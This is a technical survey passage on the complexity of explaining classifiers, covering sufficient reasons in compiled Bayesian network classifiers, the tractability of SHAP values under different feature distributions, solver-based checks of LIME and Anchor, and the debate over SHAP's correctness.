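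Listing all the reasons can take a long time simply because there are so many. A fairer standard is output-polynomial time, meaning time polynomial in the combined size of the input and the list. De Colnet and Marquis show that an output-polynomial algorithm for ordered diagrams or decision trees would yield one for a long-standing open problem, which is to list all the minimal sets of people that include a member of every committee. For decision trees, there is an algorithm that is only slightly slower than output-polynomial.

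### General networks and several classes

*Compiling Bayesian Network Classifiers into Decision Graphs* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2019) extended compilation to networks of any structure, but only for classifiers with two classes. Zhang and Darwiche's 2026 algorithm handles any number of classes and builds a circuit for each.

The algorithm works along part of a junction tree. A link in this tree separates the features on the class's side, which the algorithm sets first, from the rest. For each combination of values of the link's variables, the algorithm computes the joint probability of that combination, the class and the features already set, then subtracts the corresponding probability for a rival class.

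Suppose the link contains one hidden two-valued variable and the differences are 0.10 and 0.02. The remaining features can only multiply these differences by non-negative numbers before they are added, so the rival can never win. If the class beats every rival in this way, the program can skip the remaining features. With differences of 0.10 and −0.05, it has to continue. The program collects all the cases outside the class, and negating the resulting circuit gives the circuit for the class. In this form, the complete reason again takes linear time to compute.

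For a network of n variables, the running time is O(n · exp(w)), where w is the largest of three numbers:

- the width of the junction tree
- the number of features already set plus the number of variables in the current node of the tree, at its largest along the main path
- the number of features in a side branch plus the width of that branch, at its largest

At the end of the main path, every feature is either already set or in the current node, so w is at least the number of features. The bound on the circuit's number of nodes is the number of features times an exponential in that number, so it is not polynomial even when the treewidth is small.

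The bound still improves on running inference separately for every case. On the Andes network, with 22 features, w averaged 27.7, while the corresponding exponent for separate inference is 40. Skipping features can save much more, but the worst-case bound does not reflect this.

Zhang and Darwiche tested both algorithms on 554 two-class problems from five networks, with at most 30 features and a limit of four hours per problem. The new algorithm solved 492 and the 2019 algorithm solved 166. On four hard problems from Andes, each with a different class variable, the results were:

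| Class variable | Time, 2019 | Time, 2026 | Nodes, 2019 | Nodes, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TK | 11,708 s | 12 s | 47 | 5 |
| CNBG | 24,374 s | 30 s | 2,893 | 2,453 |
| MDA | 26,614 s | 1,936 s | 5,454 | 2,894 |
| VKE | 27,495 s | 262 s | 2,107 | 1,725 |

The circuits have far fewer nodes than there are possible cases (4,194,304). For CNBG, 2,453 nodes are enough to describe the 1,719,892 cases that belong to the class.

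With several classes, a user can also ask why the decision was one class and not another. In an example by Zhang and Darwiche, the classifier diagnoses disease type 2 in a patient with high blood pressure, a normal heart rate and a positive scan. A circuit for "not type 0" shows which changes would have led to type 0, such as a low heart rate together with a negative scan.

### Naive Bayes without compilation

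*Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) shows how to find a smallest sufficient reason for a naive Bayes classifier's decision by sorting the features, without compiling the classifier.

For the student with four "yes" values, the worst-case total, with all four changed to "no", is −8.68. Fixing a feature at "yes" raises this total by the difference in the last column of the admissions table. The algorithm picks features from the largest difference down until their sum exceeds 8.68. Grades and work experience give 5.57 + 5.38 = 10.95, so these two form a smallest reason. This method always finds a smallest reason because no other set of the same size has a larger sum. Sorting the n differences takes time proportional to n log n.

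To list all the reasons, the algorithm goes through the features in the same order and tries both including and excluding each one. When the sum exceeds 8.68, the included features form a reason and the branch ends. The algorithm also abandons a branch if adding all the remaining features would not bring the sum above 8.68. The last feature added to a reason has the smallest difference in the set, and the sum was too small without it. Removing any other feature would lower the sum at least as much, so every set found is minimal. The student has two further reasons. One consists of first application, exam and grades, and the other has work experience instead of grades. The time between one reason and the next is also at most proportional to n log n.

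Marques-Silva and colleagues tested this on classifiers for 37 data sets and 94,174 cases. Listing up to a million reasons for a case never took more than 12 seconds. For comparison, they converted the features to two-valued ones, retrained the classifiers and ran a compiler based on Shih and colleagues' work. The compiler handled only nine of the 37 classifiers within two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory. On those nine, listing the reasons from the compiled form took 4 to 20 times longer than the direct method, even excluding compilation time.

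| Task | Arbitrary network | Ordered diagram | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a set of values | co-NP^PP-complete | linear time | linear time |
| Find one reason | co-NP^PP-hard | polynomial time | n log n |
| Find a smallest reason | co-NP^PP-hard | NP-hard, linear time if monotone | n log n |
| List all reasons | co-NP^PP-hard | no output-polynomial algorithm known | n log n per reason |

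### Bounded treewidth

Chubarian and colleagues study what lies between naive Bayes and arbitrary networks. They consider classifiers in which every variable except the class is a two-valued feature and no table entry is zero. The logarithm of the odds is then a sum of terms, each involving only one variable and its parents. In the congestion network there are two such terms:

| Term | Values |
|---|---|
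| Season | −1.39 in winter, −2.94 otherwise |
| Allergy and congestion | 2.08 for congestion alone, 0.31 for both, −1.50 for neither, −1.79 for allergy alone |

To check whether S=0 guarantees "no flu", a program adds −2.94 to the largest value in the second row. The result, −0.86, is below zero, so S=0 is sufficient. In a larger network of small treewidth, variable elimination with maxima finds the highest possible total in polynomial time. Finding one sufficient reason by removing values one at a time therefore also takes polynomial time. This result follows from the sum but is not a theorem in the paper. It assumes there are no hidden variables, because with them the check can be co-NP-complete even at small treewidth.

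The paper's own result is that approximate compilation can produce an ordered diagram with error at most ε. For n features, treewidth k and table entries of q binary digits, the diagram's size is polynomial in n^k, q and 1/ε. The compiler orders the features along a path decomposition and tracks the running total and the values needed for later terms. It then merges nodes with similar totals.

The approximate diagram's error is measured under the network's own distribution, so the diagram may misclassify rare cases, but a sufficient reason must hold for those too. Suppose the network's decision is "yes" for all but one very improbable combination of features, and the diagram outputs "yes" for every combination. The diagram's only sufficient reason is then the empty set, which is not sufficient for the network.

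## Shapley values under a probability model

A sufficient reason only guarantees a decision, while SHAP values measure how much each feature contributed to it. They are based on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a group's joint winnings among its players. In 2017 Lundberg and Lee applied this rule to predictions under the name SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. SHAP treats the features of a case as the players and divides among them the difference between the model's output for that case and its average output.

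### The definition

For a case with n features, the SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_T [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(T and i) − v(T) ]

where T runs over all sets of features that do not include i. The number v(T) is the model's expected output when only the features in T are known. The second bracket is the change in this expectation on learning feature i as well. The weight in the first bracket is the probability that, in a random order of all n features, exactly those in T come before i. A SHAP value is therefore the average change that a feature causes when an observer learns the features in random order.

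The decision function found earlier outputs 1 (flu) when S=1, A=0 and C=1, and 0 otherwise. We apply it to the patient with S=0, A=1 and C=1, assuming that the three features are independent and each value has probability 1/2.

| Known features | Expected output |
|---|---|
| none | 1/8 |
| C=1 | 1/4 |
| any set that includes S=0 or A=1 | 0 |

Congestion comes first in two of the six orders and raises the expectation from 1/8 to 1/4. In the other four it changes nothing, so its SHAP value is (2 × 1/8)/6 = +1/24. The season comes first in two orders and lowers the expectation by 1/8. In the order C, S, A it lowers the expectation by 1/4, and in the remaining three orders it changes nothing, because the observer already knows about the allergy. The season's SHAP value is therefore −(2 × 1/8 + 1/4)/6 = −1/12, and the allergy has the same value.

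The three values add up to −1/8, which is the patient's output (0) minus the average output (1/8). Shapley values always add up to the output minus the average output, because the changes along any order do.

### Which expectation?

For a yes-or-no classifier, v(T) is the probability that the output is "yes" given the known features. This is an inference query, and answering it requires a probability distribution over the features. A decision function does not contain one, so whoever computes SHAP values has to supply it. There are also three common ways to treat the unknown features:

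- Conditional SHAP draws them from their distribution given the known features.
- Interventional SHAP draws a complete case from the distribution and overwrites the known features with the patient's values. Any dependence between known and unknown features is lost.
- Baseline SHAP copies them from one fixed reference case.

The congestion network supplies a distribution of its own. Under it, 10.8% of patients have S=1, A=0 and C=1. Among congested patients the share is 32.9%, which is one minus the same-decision probability of 0.671 computed earlier. Interventional SHAP instead sets C to 1 in every case and uses the share of all patients with S=1 and A=0, which is 45%. The same patient and the same decision function then give four different answers:

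| Variant and distribution | Season | Allergy | Congestion | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, uniform | −0.083 | −0.083 | +0.042 | −0.125 |
| Conditional, network | −0.091 | −0.091 | +0.074 | −0.108 |
| Interventional, network | −0.111 | −0.111 | +0.114 | −0.108 |
| Baseline, reference patient with flu | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |

Congestion is the largest influence in the third row, a smaller one in the first two and no influence at all in the fourth.

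Conditional SHAP can also assign a nonzero value to a feature that the model does not use. Suppose a rule outputs 1 in winter and 0 otherwise, and the case to explain is a patient seen in winter who has no allergy (A=0). The probability that a patient without an allergy is seen in winter is 0.6, so learning A=0 first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.6. With these two features, the allergy gets a conditional SHAP value of 0.05 and an interventional value of 0.

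When the features are independent, conditional and interventional SHAP coincide. In practice, the distribution often comes from a sample of data. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that a program using randomly chosen records and one using a few cluster centres may approximate different SHAP values.

### Independent features

For n features, the formula requires an expectation for each of the 2ⁿ possible sets of known features. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), this is generally infeasible for more than 20 features. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that faster exact methods need a model with structure that an algorithm can exploit.

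Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that, when the features are independent, computing SHAP values is as hard as computing the model's expected output, up to polynomial factors. A model's SHAP values can therefore be computed in polynomial time exactly when its expected output can.

One direction follows from the sum rule. Subtracting the sum of all the SHAP values from the output gives the expected output. For a yes-or-no classifier with uniform features, multiplying the expected output by the number of possible cases gives the number it accepts, as Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*. In the example, 2³ × (0 + 1/8) = 1, and the decision function does accept exactly one of the eight cases.

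For the other direction, suppose a program can compute expected outputs under any independent distribution. Van den Broeck and colleagues use it to imitate an observer who learns each feature by chance. If the patient's value of a feature has probability p, they raise it to (p + z)/(1 + z), which is the same as revealing the feature with probability z/(1 + z). With n such features, the expected output multiplied by (1 + z)ⁿ equals

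V₀ + V₁z + V₂z² + … + Vₙzⁿ

where Vₖ is the sum of v(T) over all sets of k known features. Running the program for n + 1 values of z determines all the coefficients, and the SHAP formula needs nothing else, because its weights depend only on the size of the set.

Suppose we want the SHAP value of congestion for the flu patient, with S=1, A=0 and C=1. If congestion is known, the other two features give expected outputs of 1/4, 9/16 and 25/36 for z = 0, 1 and 2. Multiplying by (1 + z)² gives 1/4, 9/4 and 25/4, so the polynomial is 1/4 + z + z². If congestion is unknown, every coefficient is half as large. The coefficients therefore differ by 1/8, 1/2 and 1/2, and weighting these differences by 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3 gives a SHAP value of 7/24. The season and the allergy have the same SHAP value by symmetry, so the total is 7/8, as the sum rule requires.

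The theorem sorts models by whether their expected output is easy to compute:

| Polynomial time | #P-hard |
|---|---|
| linear regression | logistic regression |
| decision trees | neural networks with sigmoid units |
| sums of decision trees | naive Bayes classifiers that output a probability |
| binary decision diagrams | arbitrary lists of clauses |
| lists of clauses with bounded treewidth | "or" of arbitrary "and" terms (DNF) |

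Computing the expected output of a logistic regression is surprisingly hard, even though the output for a single case is just a weighted sum passed through an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The proof shows that the expected output can be used to count the even splits in the partition problem, which is #P-hard. Each number becomes a feature, and the weights are so large that the curve is almost a step. The output is then close to 1 if the numbers whose features are 1 add up to more than half the total, and close to 0 otherwise. For the numbers 3, 2 and 1, three of the eight subsets add up to more than half the total, so the expected output is about 3/8 if all subsets are equally likely. It would be about 1/2 if no even split existed, and we can calculate the number of even splits from the difference.

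A naive Bayes classifier's probability has the same S-shaped form, so its SHAP values are #P-hard to compute, although sorting the features is enough to find a smallest sufficient reason. SHAP values for the log-odds are easy to compute because the log-odds are a sum with one term per feature, and each feature's SHAP value is its term minus that term's average. For the student with "yes" on all four features in the admissions example, the SHAP value of good grades is half of 5.57, or about 2.8, if both values of every feature are equally likely.

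### Counting inside a circuit

Compiling a decision function into a suitable circuit also makes its SHAP values easy to compute when the features are independent. Arenas and colleagues give a direct algorithm for circuits in which the inputs of an "and" gate share no features and the inputs of an "or" gate are never true together. Ordered decision diagrams and decision trees are special cases of these circuits.

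The algorithm works from the inputs to the output and computes the numbers V₀, V₁, … for each gate. For the flu patient, the gate "S=1" has the list (1/2, 1), because it is true with probability 1/2 when the season is unknown and probability 1 when it is known. The gate "A=0" has the same list. At an "and" gate, the algorithm multiplies the entries of the inputs' lists and adds the products that have the same total number of known features. Here this gives (1/4, 1, 1), the coefficients found above. At an "or" gate, it adds the lists after adjusting for features that appear in only one input.

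The number of arithmetic steps grows with the size of the circuit times the square of the number of features. For the 630-node diagram that classifies members of Congress by 16 votes, this is on the order of 160,000 steps. But computing the Shapley values this way assumes that the votes are independent, whereas the classifier works because party members vote alike.

Arenas and colleagues show that computing SHAP values is #P-hard if either condition on the gates is dropped. They also show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can approximate SHAP values for DNF formulas to within a small relative error, even though a fast randomised method can approximately count such formulas' solutions. Approximate counts are not enough because a SHAP value is a difference, which can be close to zero even when both of its parts are large. No efficient randomised algorithm can even tell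 reliably which of two features has the higher value.

A small additive error is easier to guarantee. A program can draw a random order of the features and a random case, then record how the output changes when the feature takes the patient's value. For outputs between 0 and 1, averaging about 74,000 such changes gives an interventional SHAP value to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, for any number of features. Estimating conditional SHAP this way would require drawing the unknown features given the known ones, which is hard in a general network.

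Numerical integration can also give exact values. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) treats models in which each known feature multiplies the output by a fixed factor. With n features, the SHAP value is then the integral of a polynomial of degree n − 1. A standard integration rule with m points is exact up to degree 2m − 1, so 50 points are enough for 100 features.

### Features that depend on one another

Conditional SHAP is hard for almost any model under a naive Bayes distribution. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved it NP-hard even when the model just outputs the class variable X₀, which counts as one of the features. If X₀ = 1, the expected output before the observer learns X₀ is the posterior probability that X₀ = 1, given the features learned so far. Afterwards it is 1. The SHAP value of X₀ is therefore 1 minus the average of these posteriors. Each posterior is easy to compute, but the average covers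 2ⁿ sets of features.

The proof again encodes a list of numbers. Each number becomes a feature that multiplies the odds of X₀ by a very large factor, and the prior is so low that the posterior is close to 1 only if the known numbers add up to more than half the total. A set of features and its complement have equal weight in the average. If no even split exists, exactly one of the two adds up to more than half, and the SHAP value is about 1/2. If an even split exists, both of its halves give posteriors close to 0, which raises the value. For 4, 1 and 1, which cannot be split evenly, the SHAP value of X₀ is about 1/2, and for 3, 2 and 1 it is about 7/12.

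A naive Bayes network has treewidth 1, so small treewidth does not make conditional SHAP easy, but the arrangement of the variables matters. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2024) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for decision trees when the features form a Markov chain, in which each feature depends directly only on the one before, and all transition probabilities are positive. A chain also has treewidth 1, but once some of its features are known, an unknown feature depends only on the nearest known feature on either side, so an algorithm can process the gaps between known features from left to right. In the naive Bayes network, the probability of X₀ depends on all the known features together.

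Conditional SHAP is also #P-hard when the distribution is a data set in which each of m records has probability 1/m, even for a model that outputs the value of a single feature. One pass through the data gives the expected output of any model, but conditional SHAP is hard because the set of matching records changes with the set of known features.

This result cleared up a confusion about TreeSHAP, a popular program for decision trees. Its designers claimed that it computes conditional values exactly in polynomial time. Van den Broeck and colleagues give a counterexample with six records and two features, where (0,0) and (1,1) occur twice and the other two combinations once. When the second feature is 0, the first is 0 with probability 2/3, but the algorithm uses 1/2, the frequency of 0 for the first feature in the whole data set. That value is correct for interventional SHAP.

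*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows that for decision trees, sums of trees and linear regression, interventional and baseline SHAP take polynomial time when the features follow any hidden Markov model, while conditional SHAP is #P-hard. In a hidden Markov model, a chain of unobserved states generates the features. A naive Bayes network with an unobserved class is the special case in which the state never changes.

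Low treewidth helps with interventional SHAP, although the argument here is a derivation, not a published theorem. A decision tree's output is a sum over its leaves, and a case reaches a leaf if each feature on the path has the required value. Suppose a coin flip decides for each feature whether it is known. The chance that the feature has the required value then depends on only one variable of the network, so including this chance as a factor adds no edge to the moral graph. Variable elimination can therefore compute the expected output at the network's usual width. Repeating this for n different coin biases separates the contributions of the sets of known features by size, as in the method for independent features.

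For decision trees, sums of trees and linear regression, the results are:

| Distribution of the features | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Markov chain with positive probabilities | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Naive Bayes | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Hidden Markov model | polynomial time | #P-hard |
| Records of a data set | polynomial time | #P-hard |
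| Bayesian network of bounded treewidth | polynomial time (derivation) | NP-hard |

If P ≠ NP, no hard entry has a polynomial-time algorithm. The proofs do not use the exponential time hypothesis.

### Forests and neural networks

Baseline SHAP involves no probabilities, but it is still hard to compute for some models, such as forests that take a majority vote of their trees. It is easy for forests that add up their trees' outputs, because the SHAP values of the sum are the sums of the trees' SHAP values.

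Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues prove this by turning a 3-SAT formula with m clauses into a forest. Each clause gets a small tree that votes "yes" if the clause holds and an extra feature X is 1. Another m − 1 trees always vote "no", so a "yes" majority requires all m clauses to hold. The earlier formula, with three clauses, gives a forest of five trees. Every feature is 1 in the case to be explained and 0 in the reference case, so each set of known features corresponds to one assignment of truth values. Adding X to the known features changes the majority vote only when the assignment satisfies the formula, so the SHAP value of X is positive exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

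Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, identify a broad class of models whose exact interventional SHAP values can be computed efficiently. A tensor network is a collection of tables linked by shared indices, much like the tables in variable elimination, and a tensor train is a tensor network whose tables form a chain. Computing the values is #P-hard for arbitrary tensor networks, but takes polynomial time if both the model and the distribution are tensor trains. With polynomially many processors, the time for tensor trains grows only with the square of the logarithm of the input size. Decision trees, sums of trees and linear models can be rewritten as tensor trains, so their SHAP values can also be computed in parallel.

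The same paper examines binarised neural networks, whose weights and signals take only two values. Each neuron reverses some of its inputs, then fires if at least R of the results are on. Computing SHAP values is hard even with one hidden layer, because that layer can have a neuron for each clause of a formula, and the output neuron can require all of them to fire. The paper states only that the problem is NP-hard, but it is #P-hard, because the sum rule turns the SHAP values into a count of the formula's solutions.

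Limiting the width, the largest number of neurons in a layer, does help. A program can convert a network of width W into a tensor train in time R^W times a polynomial in the depth and the number of inputs, where R is the largest firing threshold. With R = 5, R^W is about 10 million at width 10 and 95 trillion at width 20. The problem is fixed-parameter tractable in W and R together. If only W is bounded, the time is still polynomial, but the exponent grows with W. Width therefore plays a role similar to that of treewidth in inference, and a deep, narrow network can be easier to explain exactly than a shallow, wide one.

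For neural networks in general, *Verified SHAP* (2026) offers provable lower and upper bounds on the exact interventional values.

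## Whether an explanation must be exact

Some model classes allow exact answers to explanation queries, and for others exact answers are probably out of reach. One possible conclusion is that anyone who needs reliable explanations should choose the model accordingly. The argument has four steps:

1. An explanation makes a claim about a model, and the claim can be true or false.
2. A method without a guarantee can produce a false claim and give no sign of it.
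3. For many explanation queries, no efficient method with a guarantee exists for unrestricted models, if standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP hold.
4. Where explanations carry weight, as in medicine or lending, people should therefore choose a model class whose explanation queries they can answer exactly.

### What an explanation claims

A sufficient reason is either true or false. If "allergy" is a sufficient reason for the decision "no flu", then every patient with an allergy gets that decision, and a single exception would refute it. Anchor, a program that searches for short if-then rules, produces similar-looking rules with a weaker guarantee. *MAnchors* (2025) defines a rule's precision as the expected share of matching inputs that get the same prediction, and requires only that this share probably exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 95%, a rule can meet this requirement and still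 fail for one matching input in twenty.

A SHAP value averages a feature's contribution over the different orders in which the features could become known. *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* gives the example of a health-care worker with a fever. The fever raises the estimated risk of infection by 0.10 if the doctor learns of it before the swab result, but by only 0.03 after a positive swab. Most users who read that fever "contributed" a certain amount probably do not have an average over such orders in mind.

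According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, when two attribution methods disagree, it usually makes no sense to ask which is correct, because each defines importance by its own axioms. Such disagreement is common. The survey cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. But once the user chooses a definition, the quantity it defines has a correct value, and an estimate can differ from it.

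### Checking heuristic explanations with a solver

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, tested Anchor and LIME. LIME fits a simple linear model to a classifier's outputs near the case being explained. They trained boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, on five data sets and translated each model into logical constraints. For every distinct record, they then used a solver to look for an input that matches the explanation but that the model classifies differently.

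In a small model that classifies animals, for example, Anchor explained why a pit viper is a reptile with four features, including the absence of hair and milk. A toad has the same four features, and the model classifies it as an amphibian. A correct explanation needed six features. On the five main data sets, the solver found counterexamples for these shares of the explanations:

| Data set | Records | LIME | Anchor |
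|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 5,579 | 61.3% | 80.5% |
| Lending | 4,414 | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 94.1% | 99.4% |
| Compas (reoffending) | 778 | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| German (credit) | 1,000 | 85.3% | 99.7% |

These rates are based on a stricter standard than either program is designed to meet. Anchor is designed to produce rules with high precision, but a single exception anywhere in the input space counts here as a failure. LIME produces weights, which the researchers turned into a rule by choosing as many features as a minimal sufficient reason contains. In another 2019 experiment, Narodytska and others used a less strict test. They encoded a classifier and an Anchor rule as a formula, then used approximate counting to estimate how many inputs matching the rule get the predicted class.

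Many counterexamples also describe people who cannot exist. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) reports a larger experiment with 62 data sets that takes this into account. A program first extracted rules that hold without exception in the training data, such as "a married man is a husband". On average these rules were more than 99% accurate on new records. The researchers then checked explanations twice, once against all inputs and once against only those that obey the rules. The ranges below cover decision lists (chains of if-then rules), boosted trees and binarised neural networks:

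| Program | Correct, all inputs | Correct, plausible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6–38% | 31–61% |
| SHAP | 49–73% | 92–95% |
| Anchor | 7–24% | 70–74% |

The second column is the fairer test, but more than a quarter of Anchor's explanations fail even that. SHAP's score is inflated because the researchers included every feature whose SHAP value supported the decision, and a longer list is more likely to be sufficient. Most of the correct lists contained features that the solver could remove.

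Both experiments support the claim that a heuristic can be wrong without any sign of it. They do not show that sampling is at fault, because sampling error can be bounded. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), which describes a forerunner of Anchor, used such bounds to choose between rules. By the formula given earlier for forward sampling, 18,445 random inputs that match a rule are enough to estimate its precision to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, for any model. These inputs are easy to draw if the features are independent, but can be hard to draw under a general Bayesian network.

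Sampling cannot establish that a rule has no exceptions. A rule that fails for one matching input in a million would pass all 18,445 checks about 98% of the time. Such rare exceptions hardly matter to a physician who wants to understand a typical case, but an auditor who has to certify that a protected feature can never change a decision needs to rule them out.

### Hard in general, often workable in practice

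The earlier hardness results for sufficient reasons and SHAP values are settled, but they are worst-case results and give little indication of how long it will take to explain a particular model. Marzouk and colleagues add that KernelSHAP, a widely used approximation, has no formal guarantee.

In the experiment with 62 data sets, the exact method was usually faster than the heuristics, although finding a sufficient reason is computationally hard for all three kinds of model:

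| Average time per explanation | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarised networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sufficient reason | 0.002 s | 0.08 s | 0.2 s |
| Anchor | 3.8 s | 0.35 s | 11 s |
| SHAP | 43 s | 0.006 s | 183 s |

The models were small, with 25 shallow trees per class and at most 64 neurons in a hidden layer, so the times may not apply to larger ones. The times also varied between data sets. Ignatiev and colleagues took an average of 63 seconds to compute a smallest explanation to replace an incorrect one from Anchor on the German credit data, but less than two seconds on each of the other four sets.

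Marques-Silva (2026), in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, sorts model classes by how hard it is to find one reason, in theory and in practice. Naive Bayes classifiers, decision trees and monotone classifiers have polynomial-time algorithms for this. Random forests, boosted trees and decision lists are hard in theory but manageable in practice. Neural networks and Bayesian networks are hard in both. He cites the 2018 compiler for Bayesian networks, but compilers have improved since then, so fewer of these networks are now hard in practice.

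Users also know when an exact method has failed, because a solver that runs out of time returns no answer. They can then turn to an estimate with an error bound. A team can therefore train the model it prefers, run the exact queries on it, and consider a more restricted class of models only if too many queries fail. Worst-case running time matters more to a lender who must promise in advance to explain every refusal within seconds.

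### The dispute over SHAP

An exact number can still mislead if it measures something other than what the user wanted to know. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) raise this objection to SHAP in *Explainability is NOT a Game*. They call a feature irrelevant to a decision if it belongs to no sufficient reason. For the congested patient with an allergy who came in a season other than winter, the decision has two sufficient reasons, the season and the allergy. Congestion is in neither, yet its SHAP value is +1/24 when features are uniform and independent.

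In their main example, a classifier has four two-valued features and outputs 1 when the first is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. If all four are 0, the output is 0. The only sufficient reason for this output is that the last three features are 0, so changing the first makes no difference. But the first feature has a SHAP value of +0.172 and the others have −0.120 each, which makes the irrelevant feature look the most important.

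Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four two-valued features. In 99.67% of them, an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero value in at least one case, and in 61.72% an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in at least one case. Their counts imply that such a reversal occurs in only about 10% of all cases. These functions also do not resemble a sample of trained classifiers. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) replies that there are enough counterexamples to show that arbitrarily many classifiers are affected. This is true, but it does not show how often the problem occurs in the classifiers people use.

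*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example that is harder to dismiss. A model outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. If x₁ = 0, it outputs 3/2 when x₂ = 1 and −1/2 when x₂ = 0. When both features are 1, x₁ alone fixes the output, but its SHAP value is 0, while x₂ gets 0.25. Learning x₁ before x₂ raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1, learning it after x₂ lowers the expected output from 5/4 to 1, and the two changes cancel.

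Defenders of SHAP can reasonably reply that, by definition, a Shapley value has to be zero only if the feature never changes the expected output, and congestion does change it when the observer learns of it first. According to *InstaSHAP* (2025), the Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the features involved. Congestion's own effect is +1/8, its half-shares of two pairwise interactions total −1/8, and its third of the three-way interaction is 1/24, so its Shapley value is 1/24. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) acknowledges that the game-theoretic axioms need not match users' intuitions, and suggests that whether this is a problem depends on the explanation's purpose.

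*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) defends the Shapley framework differently, attributing the trouble to missing causal information. This may explain some odd results with correlated features, but it does not remove the credit congestion receives in the uniform example, because the features there are independent.

Létoffé and colleagues also quote researchers who defend SHAP by pointing to its part in published discoveries and to more than 34,000 citations of the original paper, and reply that popularity cannot establish rigour. Citations are indeed no evidence of correctness, but a discovery that other methods later confirm would show that SHAP can suggest good hypotheses, though not that any single SHAP value is a safe basis for a decision.

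The critics are right that SHAP values do not identify the facts that guarantee a decision, but as the defenders point out, they were never defined to do so. A physician can get a sensible answer from SHAP about whether congestion counted for or against flu, but she needs the sufficient reasons to know which facts guarantee the decision.

The critics keep the Shapley formula but change its value function, v(T). *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the problem to v(T) and proposes a replacement, which Létoffé and colleagues define as 1 if the features in T guarantee the decision and 0 otherwise. For the congested patient, season and allergy then each get 1/2, and congestion gets 0.

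These corrected scores are hard to compute. For a naive Bayes classifier with two-valued features, they amount to voting power, because a set of features guarantees the decision when its total weight exceeds a quota. Computing exact Shapley values for weighted voting is #P-complete in general. The student admitted with "yes" on all four features gets scores of 1/3 each for grades and work experience and 1/6 each for first application and exam.

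Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for the corrected scores, so the critics' program, nuSHAP, estimates them by sampling, with an error bound. For complex models, it also checks whether a set of features is sufficient by testing a sample of inputs rather than all of them. Even strong advocates of rigour therefore accept a bounded error when exact computation is impractical.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features under nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 data sets, using an overlap score from 0 to 1. The average score ranged from 0 on images of handwritten digits to 0.84 on the small Iris data set. They see essentially no correlation, but that claim is too strong for Iris. Low overlap is to be expected from programs that measure different things, and it does not show that SHAP estimates its own quantity badly.

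### Exact and still unhelpful

An exact explanation can be too long to use. On the German credit data, minimal sufficient reasons contained nine of the 21 features on average and up to 15. Excluding implausible inputs cut the average size of the smallest reason from 7.5 features to 3.0 for binarised networks on the Adult data, but the guarantee then depends on the rules extracted to identify those inputs. Accepting a precision of 95% instead of 100% can also give a shorter reason, and may be the better choice for many readers.

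An exact value may also be a poor guide to action. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) considers a score of x₁ − x₂² for a person with x₂ = 4. The exact SHAP value of x₂ is −3 if x₂ is uniformly distributed between 2 and 5 in the population, and +12 if it is uniformly distributed between 2 and 8. Raising x₂ lowers this person's score in both cases.

Errors in the learned tables carry over into exact answers. In the congestion network, 10% of people with neither illness are congested. If a clinic estimates this as 4% and gets every other number right, the classifier predicts flu for every congested patient without an allergy, in any season, and "not winter" is no longer a sufficient reason for "no flu". A clinic with records of 100 people who have neither illness would get an estimate this low about one time in forty. The exact computation establishes what is true of the clinic's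 network, but whether it also holds for patients is a statistical question.

### Choosing a model for its explanations

In a 2019 paper, Rudin recommends interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. She argues that a simple explanation that always agreed with a black box would make the black box unnecessary, while one that sometimes disagrees with it is wrong in those cases. She also argues that interpretable models often lose little or no accuracy on tabular data with meaningful features.

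| Position | Advice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal explanation | compute sufficient reasons, or scores based on them | reasons may be long, and large models may defeat the solver |
| Sampling-based attribution | keep the most accurate model and estimate contributions | the error may have no bound, and users may misread averages |
| Interpretable models | use a model that people can read | the model may be less accurate |

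Marques-Silva lists Rudin's paper among those whose core premises he considers disproved. Formal methods are useful even for readable models. In the decision diagram for flu, a patient with an allergy in winter follows the path "winter, allergy" to "no flu", although the allergy alone is enough. The longer reason is true but redundant, and a short computation can remove "winter" from it. This redundancy is a reason to run exact queries on decision trees, but it doesn't justify avoiding the trees.

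In the experiment with 62 data sets, the readable decision lists averaged 76.5% accuracy on new records, about the same as boosted trees (76.2%) but about four points below binarised networks (80.3%). The comparison was not designed to find each method's best accuracy, since the boosted trees were small and the researchers had divided numeric features into a few intervals.

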